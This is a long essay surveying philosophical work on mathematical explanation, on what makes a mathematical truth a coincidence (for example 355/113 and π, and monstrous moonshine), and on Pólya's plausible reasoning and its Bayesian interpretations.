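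D'Alessandro and Lehet object that an explanation can come before the question. For a long time nobody thought to ask why a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Then algebraists studied number systems in which the corresponding statement fails. Among the numbers x + y√–5, where x and y are whole numbers, 2 can't be broken into smaller factors. Yet it divides (1 + √–5)(1 – √–5), which equals 6, without dividing either factor. According to D'Alessandro and Lehet, the statement holds for ordinary whole numbers because they factor into primes in only one way. Like Steiner's preferred proof about √2, this explanation may only move the difficulty into the proof of unique factorization. Still, the example suggests that people can sometimes recognize an explanation without first having a question in mind.

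Some skeptics go further and doubt that mathematicians look for explanations at all. Resnik and Kushner wrote that mathematicians "rarely describe themselves as explaining", while Steiner thought they routinely distinguish explanatory proofs from others. Hafner and Mancosu collected passages in which mathematicians do talk of explaining. Lange thought these passages decisively refuted Resnik and Kushner, but Zelcer dismissed them as exotic. A few examples can't show how common such talk is, so Mejía-Ramos, Alcock and colleagues, in *Using corpus linguistics to investigate mathematical explanation*, searched about 31 million words of mathematics papers and 59 million words of physics papers for "explain" and related expressions. They then repeated the search on a second pair of collections of about the same size. Mathematicians used these expressions about half as often as physicists, and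 about half as often as people do in everyday English. In *"Explanatory" talk in mathematics research papers*, Mejia-Ramos and Inglis (2016) also found that physicists write disproportionately more often about explaining *why*.

These results count against both extreme positions, but low counts are weak evidence that explanation is unimportant. A similar search of 781 articles in the journal *Science* found such words in only about 45 percent, although hardly anyone doubts that scientists seek explanations. Word counts are also unreliable because authors may use "explain" when describing their notation, or give the reason for a theorem without using the word.

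D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, tried to avoid this problem by having a language model search for the idea instead of the word. He gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a random sample of 5,000 mathematics papers, 25 at a time, with a long description of what philosophers mean by mathematical explanation. He then had the model discard its weaker examples, which left about 1,250 from 735 papers. In one, the authors promise to "demystify" a formula that adds up fractions yet always produces a polynomial. A search for "explain" would have missed this passage.

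D'Alessandro estimates that about 20 percent of these examples were clear, another 20 percent were poor, and the rest were borderline. If the same proportions apply to the papers, about 3 percent of the sample clearly appeal to explanation, and about 12 percent at least arguably do. Combinatorics contributed about 19 percent more than its share of papers, and probability and statistics about 23 percent less. All these figures are rough because they depend on one model's selection and one philosopher's estimate.

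If Steiner meant that such remarks appear in most papers, he was wrong. But D'Alessandro points out that much of a typical paper consists of standard arguments and calculations, where authors have little reason to discuss anything except correctness. Mathematicians may also care about understanding without mentioning it in print. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, and quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who measured success by whether mathematicians' work helps people understand.

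### Whether mathematicians agree

Resnik and Kushner also called people's intuitions about explanatory proofs "weak, sparse and ill-defined". If they are right, mathematicians should often disagree about which proofs explain. In an early study, Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate the same proof on 20 adjectives, and found no high level of agreement. This seemed to support the prediction, but "explanatory" was not one of the adjectives. Inglis and Aberdein had included it in a previous survey, in which 255 mathematicians each rated a proof they had recently read on 80 adjectives. Proofs that scored high on "explanatory" tended to be rated useful and precise but not intricate.

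Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, directly tested whether mathematicians agree on how well proofs explain. They showed 38 mathematicians pairs of proofs of the same theorem, a simple statement about the roots of a cubic polynomial, and asked which proof explained it better. People compare two things more consistently than they score one. The researchers told participants to judge how well each proof accounts for the theorem, regardless of whether it would help any particular person understand it.

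There were nine proofs and 760 judgments. From these the researchers calculated a score for each proof, using a standard model in which a proof with score s beats a proof with score t with probability

eˢ/(eˢ + eᵗ).

A proof one point ahead should therefore win about 73 percent of the time. To measure agreement, D'Alessandro and Lehet divided the participants into two groups and compared the scores each group produced. They report a correlation of 0.947, where 1 would be perfect. This is very high, but it describes the scores of groups. Each proof took part in about 170 comparisons, so many disagreements between individuals could have averaged out.

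The participants preferred a short algebraic proof in ordinary prose. They rated the same argument much lower when it appeared as a two-column list of steps. An approximation with a large table of computer output also did badly, as did a proof by slicing up a cube, shown in 15 annotated pictures.

This much agreement makes it hard to argue that judgments about explanation are arbitrary, at least for simple theorems like this one. But it doesn't show whether explanation lies in the mathematics or in the reader. Mathematicians might agree because they recognize the same relation of dependence, or because they have similar memories and training. Resnik and Kushner could also accept the result. They think explanation depends on the question being asked, and the study held that question fixed by giving every participant the same theorem and instructions. A better test of their view would vary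 the question and see whether the ranking changes.

The two-column proof is more revealing because it contains the same reasoning as the prose version, so on the dependence view it should explain equally well. A defender could say that the two-column version was tiresome to read and that this influenced participants despite their instructions. That is plausible, but it creates a problem for the dependence view, which relies on mathematicians' judgments for many of its examples. If layout can influence judgments in a careful experiment, it has presumably influenced those judgments too.

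The understanding view fits this result better, since a well-written proof helps readers organize what they learn. The low rating of the cube proof is harder for Inglis and Mejía-Ramos to explain because they expect pictures combined with words to help, although 15 pictures may strain working memory more than they relieve it. They have proposed a more direct test, in which mathematicians read some proofs while making up random numbers, which occupies working memory. If their account is right, the mathematicians should rate these proofs as less explanatory than the ones they read without this task.

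### Arguments that no human can follow

A correct argument may be impossible for any human to follow, perhaps because it is too long to read or because each step requires keeping hundreds of facts in mind at once. Such an argument could still explain its theorem on the dependence view, if it traces what the theorem depends on. But even if it contains a good reason for the theorem, it explains nothing on the understanding view, because no one can follow it.

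That verdict applies only to readers with human limits. Someone who could hold a thousand items in working memory might find the argument illuminating, and Halpern's definition places no limit on memory. The verdict may also be temporary, because another mathematician might reorganize the argument into parts that people can grasp. On the understanding view, the theorem would only then gain an explanation. Mathematicians would more naturally say that they had found a reason that was there all along. A defender of the view can agree with them by using "explanation" only for whatever conveys the reason to a reader. But the defender still has to say what it means for a theorem to have a reason that nobody has understood.

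## What makes a mathematical truth a coincidence

To call a mathematical truth a coincidence is to deny that there is any such reason, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Mathematicians call some truths coincidences. The fraction 355/113 (3.14159292...) agrees with π (3.14159265...) to six decimal places. The sequence 1828 appears twice in the first ten digits of e, 2.718281828. Timothy Gowers, whom Lange quotes, puts the chance of such a pattern in random digits at one in several thousand, but adds that everyone regards it as an amusing coincidence.

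Outside mathematics, a coincidence seems to be something that might easily not have happened. Someone prays for rain and it rains the next day, but it could have stayed dry. By contrast, 355/113 could not have been further from π than it is. Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, agrees that no mathematical truth is accidental in this sense. He takes another sense from the philosopher David Owens, who defines a coincidence as an event whose parts have independent causes. The causes of the prayer had nothing to do with the causes of the rain, and this could be so even if everything that happens had to happen.

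Since mathematics has no causes, Baker considers proofs instead. To prove that 355/113 agrees with π to six decimals, one calculates π by geometry or calculus and divides 355 by 113. Neither calculation uses any part of the other, and the agreement has no proof beyond these two calculations. Baker admits that the repeated digits of e fit this description less well, because calculating the later digits involves calculating the earlier ones.

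### Sixteen numbers on a keypad

Lange's calculator numbers show how an apparent coincidence can turn out not to be one. They are the sixteen numbers produced by typing a row, column or diagonal of the keypad forwards and then backwards, and all are multiples of 37. The example comes from an unsigned note in *The Mathematical Gazette* of December 1986, whose title raised the question of whether this was a coincidence. Dividing each number by 37 proves the result (123321 = 37 × 3333, 147741 = 37 × 3993, 951159 = 37 × 25707, and so on). It also makes the result look more remarkable, because no division gives a reason to expect the next to come out evenly.

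Eric Nummela replied in the same journal in 1987, under the title "No coincidence", with the short proof that relies on the equal steps between the digits. If a is the first digit and d the step, the number is 1221(91a + 10d), a multiple of 37. The result depends on the equal steps, since typing 1, 2, 4 gives 124421, which is not a multiple of 37. But the digits don't have to form a line on the keypad. For example, 1, 3, 5 don't form a line, and 37 still divides 135531.

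The pattern is not an accident of decimal notation, because the same algebra works in any base b, where the number is always a multiple of b² + b + 1. In base ten this is 111, or 3 × 37, and in base 8 it is 73. Read in base 8, the digits 123321 stand for 42,705, which is 73 × 585. The repetition in e, however, depends on the base. In base 8, e begins 2.557605213, and no block of four digits repeats. Lange notes that none of the familiar formulas for e refers specifically to base ten, so little in them could account for a pattern in its decimal digits.

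### Coincidences as signs of a hidden theory

The mathematician Philip Davis asked in a 1981 article whether there are any coincidences in mathematics. In passages that Baker quotes, Davis called a coincidence "strong evidence for the existence of a covering theory" and even wrote that it "implies the existence of an explanation". The keypad example fits this view well, since Nummela found an explanation for it.

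The case of 355/113 partly supports Davis too. As Press (2009), in *Seemingly Remarkable Mathematical Coincidences Are Easy to Generate*, points out, the fraction comes from the continued fraction of π. To find this, one splits π into 3 and a remainder, divides 1 by the remainder, splits the result in the same way, and continues. The whole-number parts are 3, 7, 15, 1, 292, and so on. Stopping after the 7 gives 3 + 1/7, or 22/7, and stopping after the first 1 gives

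3 + 1/(7 + 1/(15 + 1/1)) = 355/113.

Stopping a continued fraction just before a large term always gives an unusually good approximation, and in the continued fraction for π, stopping just before 292 gives 355/113. So a general theory does cover 355/113, along with the best fractions for every other number. But the theory takes the value of π as given and doesn't explain why a number as large as 292 appears so early. Davis could answer that a further theory will explain the 292, but he could say the same about anything still unexplained, so no failure to find a theory would ever count against him.

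Press's own results are harder for Davis to accommodate. He had a computer write about 100 million random formulas at a time, using small whole numbers, e, π, and operations such as roots and logarithms. The computer then sorted the values and looked for pairs that nearly agreed. One result was

π ≈ (12/log 889)² + e⁻⁴,

where log is the natural logarithm. The error is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, more than a billion times smaller than that of 355/113. But 100 million formulas make about five quadrillion pairs, so some pairs are bound to come extremely close.

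This counting argument could be called a covering theory. It explains why some formula of this kind exists, but it would apply equally well to a formula with different numbers, so it doesn't explain why this one comes so close to π. It also suggests asking how many agreements a person could have noticed, a check that Davis's rule lacks. For instance, the thirteenth digits of π and e are both 9. Two unrelated strings of random digits would agree at about one place in ten, so a match somewhere in the first twenty digits is weak evidence of a connection. Zeilberger (2008) takes the opposite extreme from Davis, arguing in *Opinion 90* that many neat mathematical facts, including the repeated digits of e, hold "Just Because".

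### Counting cases

Baker also thinks that some mathematical truths may be accidents, drawing on the distinction in philosophy of science between laws of nature and accidental generalizations. Every solid sphere of gold is less than a mile across, and so is every solid sphere of enriched uranium. The statement about uranium is plausibly a law of nature, because a uranium sphere that large would explode, while the statement about gold just happens to be true. Baker counts a true mathematical generalization as accidental if it "lacks a unified, non-disjunctive proof", which means that any proof has to treat different cases separately. The more cases the best proof needs, the more accidental the truth. He suggests Goldbach's conjecture and the four-color theorem as possible examples. He offers this only as a sufficient condition, because proofs can fail to explain in other ways.

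Baker quotes a less controversial example from David Corfield. A number is "cubeprime" if it is a prime or a perfect cube. In any base, writing the number thirteen backwards gives a cubeprime. In base 10, 13 becomes 31, which is prime. In base 6, thirteen is written 21, which becomes 12, and that is 8, or 2³. The results for bases 2 to 13 are 11, 13, 7, 17, 8, 43, 41, 37, 31, 23, 13 and 1. In higher bases thirteen is a single digit, so reversing it changes nothing.

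Corfield thinks facts like this are accidental because they use unnatural notions such as "cubeprime". Baker finds the idea of a natural notion in mathematics no clearer than that of an accident. He thinks Corfield has the order of explanation backwards, and that a notion counts as unnatural if it appears only in accidental truths. He also thinks some accidents may involve only natural notions.

But the number of cases may depend on how someone writes the proof. Lange's example is the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n. When n is even, one can pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. This makes n/2 pairs, each adding up to n + 1, so the total is n(n + 1)/2. When n is odd, the middle number, (n + 1)/2, has no partner, and the total is

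(n + 1)(n – 1)/2 + (n + 1)/2,

which simplifies to the same formula. This proof makes it look like luck that the two cases agree. Writing the whole sum backwards under itself avoids the division into cases. Lange allows that someone could see this as merely a "trick for collapsing the two cases", but argues that it reveals what they have in common. Whether n is even or odd, the numbers balance around (n + 1)/2, and it doesn't matter whether that midpoint is itself one of them.

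Baker's definition depends on the best proof, so proofs that use more cases than they need don't threaten it. Proofs whose cases don't appear in the written argument are a greater threat. The greatest common divisor of the sixteen calculator numbers is 1221, and 37 divides 1221, so 37 divides them all. This argument has only one case on paper, but calculating the divisor still requires working through the list. If this counts as a unified proof, so would a similar rewrite of almost any check of finitely many cases, and truths that can be checked this way would rarely be accidental. If it doesn't count, something other than the written form must determine how many cases a proof has.

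Baker suggests supplementing the definition by asking how natural the division into cases is, and whether each case is a single object or a whole type. This would help, but it would also bring back the judgments about naturalness that he criticized in Corfield.

The number of cases in a proof is also a poor measure of how accidental a result is. The proof about 355/113 has two parts, and so does the proof of the sum formula that treats even and odd n separately. Yet 355/113 is a standard example of a coincidence, while the two halves of the sum formula have a common reason. Lange's account allows for degrees of coincidence without counting cases. On his view, a theorem that is striking for its unity but can be proved only by induction lacks a full explanation but isn't an utter coincidence.

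### Why common axioms are not enough

Baker thinks that axioms don't explain every mathematical coincidence, even though everything mathematicians can prove follows from them. For example, the values of 355/113 and π both follow from axioms, and so does their close agreement. He compares axioms to the Big Bang, which is among the causes of both a prayer for rain and the rain that follows it. The Big Bang is so remote from both events that the rain is still a coincidence, and he thinks axioms are often similarly remote from theorems.

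Remoteness can't be the whole answer, because even a nearby common cause can leave a coincidence in place. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, adapts an example of Tamar Lando's in which a child throws a wooden toy airplane that breaks in two in midair. One half lands on a piano on a balcony and strikes an A, and the other half strikes an A on a piano on another balcony. The same throw caused both notes only moments earlier, yet it is a coincidence that they match. The digits of e are a mathematical counterpart. Both appearances of 1828 come from the same short calculation with the series

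e = 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + ...,

but nothing in the series gives a reason why the digits should repeat.

Lange (2010) holds in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that the parts of a coincidence may have a common explainer but have no common explanation. The series for e is a common explainer because it helps explain each block of digits, but a common explanation would have to cover the two blocks together. Proving each fact separately and joining them with "and" doesn't provide one, because any two provable truths can be joined this way.

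De Rizzo tries to say more exactly what a common explanation needs. He thinks every explanation relies on a link, a general fact that connects what explains with what it explains. Suppose someone fires a bullet horizontally and, at the same moment, drops its cartridge case from the same height. If we ignore air resistance, they land at the same time. This is no coincidence, because the law of gravitation gives both the same downward acceleration. The laws of motion also apply to both halves of the toy airplane, but they apply to each half separately and allow the landing places to vary independently.

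For the keypad, the link is the general fact about numbers made from three digits in equal steps. The rule that two truths make a true conjunction is too general, because it would unify everything. A link that mentions only the sixteen listed numbers would be too specific. De Rizzo doubts that anyone can fully define what lies between these extremes, since the definition depends on which general facts may serve as links. Kitcher faced a similar difficulty in deciding what counts as one argument pattern.

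Whole theorems can also share an explanation. While writing his doctoral thesis, the mathematician Terry Gannon, whom Lange quotes, noticed that the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 kept turning up together. One theorem is that the cosine of a fraction of a full turn is rational only when the fraction's denominator, in lowest terms, is one of these five numbers. For example, the cosine of a sixth of a turn is 1/2, while that of a fifth is (√5 – 1)/4, which is irrational. Another theorem, about theta functions, singles out the same five numbers.

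Gannon's explanation is that these are the only whole numbers n for which at most two smaller positive numbers share no factor with n except 1. For 6 there are two, 1 and 5, while for 5 there are four. According to Lange, proofs of the two theorems explain the pattern if both use exactly this property. But if the proofs first find the list and then check each number on it, the pattern still looks accidental.

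### Monstrous moonshine

Gannon later wrote a book about the most famous apparent coincidence in modern mathematics, which involves two subjects that seemed almost completely unrelated. The first is the study of elliptic curves, which are curves defined by certain cubic equations. A function called the j-function helps to classify these curves, and one can write it as a series:

j = 1/q + 744 + 196884q + 21493760q² + ....

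The second is the theory of groups, and in particular the Monster, a finite group with about 8 × 10⁵³ members. Mathematicians study a group by letting its members act as transformations of a space. The basic ways of doing this, which can't be broken up into simpler ones, are its irreducible representations. The Monster's smallest has dimension 1, and in it every member of the group leaves everything unchanged. The next smallest has dimension 196,883. John McKay noticed that

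196,884 = 196,883 + 1.

According to Baker, many mathematicians at first thought this was pure coincidence. But the next number in the series also fits, because the third-smallest dimension is 21,296,876 and

21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1.

Mathematicians soon found that they could build all the later numbers from the Monster's dimensions too. This is trivially possible because 1 is among the dimensions and every positive whole number is a sum of 1s, but such large numbers needed surprisingly few terms.

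John Conway and Simon Norton wrote about the pattern in their 1979 paper "Monstrous Moonshine". Richard Borcherds eventually found a connection, for which he received the Fields Medal in 1998. Baker quotes Corfield's summary of it, which goes from the j-function to the Leech lattice, a highly symmetrical arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, and then to a string theory in 26 dimensions. The Monster is the symmetry group of an algebra associated with that theory. Baker concludes that moonshine was not a coincidence, because a single proof connects its two halves.

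Moonshine is the kind of case Davis had in mind. McKay's equation alone could have been luck, since mathematics contains many large numbers to compare. But it suggested where to look next, and mathematicians could test the connection against later numbers in the series, whereas Press's formula for π suggests nothing further to test. Baker observes that mathematicians accept coincidences within one theory more readily than coincidences between theories, where they usually presume a connection.

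On Baker's and Lange's accounts, the mathematicians who called McKay's equation a coincidence were mistaken, because an explanation existed that nobody had found. This conclusion is harder to reach on the understanding view, which seems to imply that the equation was a coincidence until Borcherds's work.

### Whether coincidence depends on explanation

Martin (2022), in *Indeterminacy, coincidence, and "Sourcing Newness" in mathematical research*, starts from what mathematicians use the word "coincidence" for. On this view, calling two facts a coincidence roughly suggests that it isn't worth looking for a connection between them, and saying "That's no coincidence!" suggests that it is. Martin observes that several popular textbooks use this language only to say that something is *not* a coincidence or accident. One would expect this on Martin's view, since textbook authors have more reason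 to point out useful connections than to list useless ones.

One of Martin's examples concerns an operation named after Dattathreya Kaprekar. It starts with a four-digit number whose digits aren't all the same, arranges the digits in descending and then in ascending order, and subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 3524 gives 5432 – 2345 = 3087, then 8730 – 0378 = 8352, and then 8532 – 2358 = 6174. Repeating the operation on 6174 gives 6174 again, and every starting number ends there. A computer can prove this by trying every case. But two-digit and five-digit numbers have no such common endpoint, which is some reason to doubt that there is a deeper connection to find. If Martin is right, someone who calls the result a coincidence is advising others not to spend time on it.

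This account is attractive to anyone who doubts that some proofs explain and others don't. Resnik and Kushner could accept it and still talk about coincidences. Lange had considered and rejected a similar proposal, on which a coincidence is a fact that leads to no further interesting mathematics. The keypad result is a counterexample to that proposal, because Nummela's short proof seems to leave little more to investigate, yet he was surely right to call the result no coincidence. Martin replies that the new account is different because it is mainly about how people use the word, and treats coincidences themselves as roughly "the shadows of this talk". On this account, Nummela's title can be read as meaning that the search had been worth making. But the search was worth making because one proof covers all sixteen numbers together, and Lange and Baker think the word describes that fact.

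Definitions of coincidence that appeal to surprise or improbability instead of explanation do no better. Surprise varies from person to person, and Lange argues that a truth can be unforeseen without being a coincidence. Improbability is hard to apply to truths that could not have been false. Baras argues in *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?* that a fact can call for explanation without having had a low prior probability.

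Lange also denies that a coincidence is a combination of facts that misleads people. Suppose we join every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside it. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The number seems to double with each added point, but 6 points give only 31 regions. The number of regions for n points is the sum of the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle that adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Up to n = 5, the row has no more than five entries, so the sum is exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹. This one explanation covers all five cases, so the doubling is not a coincidence, even though it is misleading. Conversely, the agreement between 355/113 and π is a coincidence that needn't mislead anyone.

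If Lange is right that coincidence has to be understood through explanation, then coincidence can't provide an independent definition of explanation. It can still help to test theories of explanation, because people often find it easier to agree that the match between the early digits of 355/113 and π is a coincidence than to agree about which proofs explain. Kitcher's theory has trouble with this test. "Calculate both numbers and compare their digits" looks like a single argument pattern with an enormous range of conclusions. If this pattern belongs to the explanatory store, then the match has an explanation, and so does every other match that can be found by calculating.

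## Pólya on evidence for unproved statements

Once mathematicians had matched three or four numbers from the j-function's series with dimensions of the Monster, they were almost certain of a connection, years before Borcherds proved it. In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, Pólya (1954) used the term "plausible reasoning" for arguments like this, which make a statement more or less credible without proving it. He described such reasoning as "hazardous, controversial, and provisional", but thought that mathematicians can't do without it, because they have to guess a theorem before they can prove it.

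### Three patterns

Pólya's basic pattern is that if a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. This would be a fallacy in a proof, since B might be true for some other reason, but scientists reason this way whenever they test a prediction.

Mazur (2012), in *Is it plausible?*, discusses one of Pólya's examples. Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3, from 11 upward, is a square plus twice a prime. For instance, 11 = 1 + 2 × 5 and 27 = 1 + 2 × 13. The conjecture interested him because it implies that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10, and so on). Euler believed this but couldn't prove it, and his belief made him more confident of the conjecture. Gauss proved the result about triangular numbers in 1796. As of 2012, nobody had proved or disproved Euler's conjecture.

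In the second pattern, B would be improbable if A were false, and verifying it makes A much more credible.

The third pattern is analogy: a conjecture becomes more credible when a similar statement turns out to be true. Pólya's main example, which Corfield recounts in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, is Euler's sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + .... A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors 1 – x/r, one for each of its roots r. The function (sin x)/x isn't a polynomial, but it resembles one in several ways, and it is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π, and so on. Euler guessed that it factors in the same way:

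(sin x)/x = (1 – x²/π²)(1 – x²/4π²)(1 – x²/9π²)...

The function also equals 1 – x²/6 + x⁴/120 – .... Comparing the x² terms gives

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6,

which is about 1.645. Adding up the series numerically confirmed this to several decimal places, and mathematicians later found a general theorem about factoring functions that covers both cases. The analogy has limits. The function eˣ is never zero, so the same reasoning would make it a product of no factors at all, which equals 1 for every x.

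Analogy also supported the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where a function closely connected with the primes equals zero. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, but the mathematician Christopher Deninger, whom Corfield quotes, thought the best reason to believe it was André Weil's proof of a counterpart in another area of mathematics.

### Deriving the patterns from Bayes's rule

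Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, points out that the first two patterns follow from Bayes's rule, which specifies how new evidence should change a probability. Here a probability measures how strongly someone believes a statement, since the statement itself is simply true or false. The rule is

P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A)/P(B).

If A implies B, then P(B given A) is 1. Let x be the probability that B would be true if A were false. Then P(B) is P(A) + (1 – P(A)) × x, and the rule becomes

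P(A given B) = P(A)/(P(A) + (1 – P(A)) × x).

Suppose someone gives a conjecture a probability of 0.3 and then verifies one of its consequences. Let x be the probability that the consequence would hold if the conjecture were false. If x is 0.9, the conjecture's new probability is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.32. If x is 0.01, it is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 0.98. The probability rises whenever x is less than 1, which is the first pattern, and it rises more the smaller x is, which is the second.

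Reasoning by analogy takes an extra step. Pólya thought that two statements are analogous to the extent that one can hope for a common ground from which both would follow. Suppose this common ground has a probability of 0.2, and that without it each statement has an independent probability of 0.3. The initial probability of each statement is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.44. Learning that one statement is true raises the probability of the common ground to about 0.45, which raises the probability of the other statement to about 0.62. The main difficulty is deciding how probable a common ground is before anyone has found it.

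### Direction and amount

Pólya believed that evidence determines only whether a conjecture becomes more or less credible. The size of the change may differ even between two experts in the same field, and may depend on what he called "inarticulate grounds".

One of Pólya's arguments for this view contained a mistake. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune where Newton's theory of gravitation had predicted an unknown planet. Since the theory implied the prediction, nobody could consistently think the theory more probable than the prediction. Pólya put the chance that a planet would lie within one degree of the predicted place at 1/180, supposing it was equally likely to be anywhere on the circle along which planets appear to move. Astronomers would then have had to give Newton's theory a probability below 1/180, which is absurd for such a well-tested theory. He concluded that it was safer to leave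 numbers out.

According to Corfield, the physicist Edwin Jaynes saw that 1/180 is the chance of finding the planet where it was predicted if Newton's theory is false and there is merely another planet somewhere. The probability of the prediction must also take into account the possibility that the theory is true. If astronomers gave the theory a probability of 0.9, the prediction had a probability slightly above 0.9, and the discovery raised the theory's probability to about 0.999. Jaynes wanted rules by which any two people with the same information would reach the same probabilities. But he saw little hope of calculating the standing of real scientific theories, because scientists' situations are too complicated.

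Corfield is more hopeful about mathematics, and moonshine shows what numbers can add. Suppose the probability of a connection between the Monster and the j-function was initially one in a million, and the chance of each match without a connection was one in a thousand. After McKay's first equation, the odds would still be about 1,000 to 1 against a connection. A second match would make them even, and a third would make them 1,000 to 1 in favor. These figures are invented, but they show how mathematicians could reasonably dismiss the first match and soon afterwards be almost certain of a connection.

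The example also partly supports Pólya. When Corfield presented it to an audience of non-mathematicians, they found the matches unconvincing. They disliked the way the sums use some dimensions more than once, as in

864,299,970 = 842,609,326 + 21,296,876 + 2 × 196,883 + 2 × 1.

Mathematicians expect this, because representations of a group often contain several copies of the same irreducible representation. Jaynes could correctly reply that the two audiences had different information, but much of what experts know is hard to state, let alone turn into a number.

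Pólya once tried to measure the strength of evidence. In Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For the icosahedron this gives 12 − 30 + 20 = 2. Pólya estimated that three numbers between 1 and 30 would fit the formula by chance about once in 60 times, so the icosahedron should multiply the odds on the formula by about 60. Corfield objects that a solid always has at least one and a half times as many edges as corners, and at least one and a half times as many edges as faces. Someone who knew this would expect a chance fit more often, so the evidence is weaker than Pólya thought. How much an example supports a formula depends on what one would otherwise have expected, which is often the least certain part of the calculation.

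### Reasoners who know every logical truth

On the usual Bayesian theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. This is a problem for mathematics because every theorem follows from the axioms. Someone certain of the axioms would have to be certain of every theorem, even unproved ones, and so could never learn anything from verifying a consequence. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Halpern faced the same problem with explanations and addressed it by letting people consider situations that are in fact impossible.

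Corfield thinks Bayesians should give up the assumption. If nobody has calculated a particular digit of π, it is surely more reasonable to bet that it is not 9 than that it is, even though the definition of π determines the digit. Bruno de Finetti, who treated probability as a measure of personal uncertainty, allowed uncertainty even about facts that anyone could calculate. Jaynes seems to have required equal probabilities for equivalent statements only after someone has established the equivalence.

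Defenders of logical omniscience reply that people who violate it can be made to lose money, because anyone who has a proof of a statement can win by taking their bets against it. But someone who knows more can also win bets about physics or elections, and losing those bets doesn't make one irrational. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a more modest requirement, that people should work something out when the likely benefit outweighs the effort. Under this requirement, someone should try a few divisions before betting on whether 91 is prime, but isn't at fault for failing to prove a theorem that took centuries.

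Franklin answers that two statements can be related in more than one way. Before the Greeks had geometrical proofs, people could measure many triangles with equal sides, find that their angles were equal, and expect the same of the next one. The later proof showed that equal sides guarantee equal angles, but it didn't make the earlier reasoning bad.

These replies make plausible reasoning in mathematics possible, but the resulting theory is less exact. Someone who gives "91 is prime" a probability of 0.6 should presumably give "7 × 13 = 91" no more than 0.4. But it is hard to say in general how many such connections a reasonable person must notice.

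### Consequences that give no support

The psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau object that Pólya's first pattern needs an exception. In *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on their blog Bayesian Spectacles, they imagine that trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays. Finding that they run every 15 minutes today supports the claim that today is Monday only if they don't do so every day of the week. If they do, x is 1 in the formula above and the probability doesn't change.

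Wagenmakers and Gronau guess that this may never happen in mathematics, having tried a few conjectures without finding a case. But Goldbach's conjecture is an easy case. It says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This implies that there are infinitely many primes, since sums of two primes from a finite list could not reach every even number. For anyone who already knows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, this consequence is no evidence for Goldbach's conjecture.

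The information that verifies a consequence of a conjecture can even refute the conjecture. Corfield, developing a criticism by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, supposes that someone is looking for a number and suspects that it is divisible by 4, which would make it even. The person then learns that the number is either 2 or 6, which confirms that it is even but rules out divisibility by 4. So one has to judge a conjecture by everything one has learned, not only by the verified consequence.

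Mazur also warns that if a proof works for a special case but fails in general, the reason it fails may be a sign that the general statement is false.

### Checking Goldbach's conjecture

Pólya introduces Goldbach's conjecture by imagining someone who happens to notice that 3 + 7 = 10, 3 + 17 = 20 and 13 + 17 = 30. To test whether other even numbers are also sums of two primes, the person tries 60. Subtracting 3 leaves 57 and subtracting 5 leaves 55, neither of which is prime, but subtracting 7 leaves 53, which is. The conjecture would have been refuted if no such pair existed for 60. Finding one only makes it more credible, and Pólya leaves readers to decide how much.

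Goldbach proposed the conjecture to Euler in 1742. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, Euler checked it up to 1,000, and by 2014 computers had checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. It was still unproved in August 2025, when the entry was last revised.

The number of checked cases is enormous, but counting cases can't establish a statement about infinitely many numbers. Suppose that someone who knows nothing about a bag of black and white balls draws m balls, replacing each one, and they are all white. By a rule of Laplace's, the chance that the next n will all be white is

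(m + 1)/(m + n + 1).

If n equals m, this is about one half, and as n grows it approaches zero. So if even numbers were like balls in a bag, the checks would make it about as likely as not that Goldbach's conjecture holds for the next 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers, and practically certain that it fails somewhere. Laplace's rule gives this result because it assigns zero initial probability to every ball being white. To become confident of a general statement, one needs some other reason to think it might hold without exception.

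Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checked cases give no support to general statements about numbers, because the cases are all "minute", meaning that people can write them in ordinary decimal notation, including exponents but not exponents of exponents. Infinitely many numbers are larger, and size is known to affect how numbers behave. For example, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is slightly too high wherever anyone has calculated it. Littlewood proved that it is too low for some larger x, and this seems to happen first near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

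Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), reverses this conclusion. He still thinks the sample is biased, but now believes the bias makes it better evidence. Measuring 1,000 professional athletes tests a supposed limit on human strength better than measuring 1,000 ordinary people, because the athletes are more likely to exceed it. Baker thinks the numbers up to 1,000 are similarly severe tests. They include squares, primes and Fibonacci numbers in unusual variety, and general statements often fail at the extremes. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has to exclude 2, the smallest even number.

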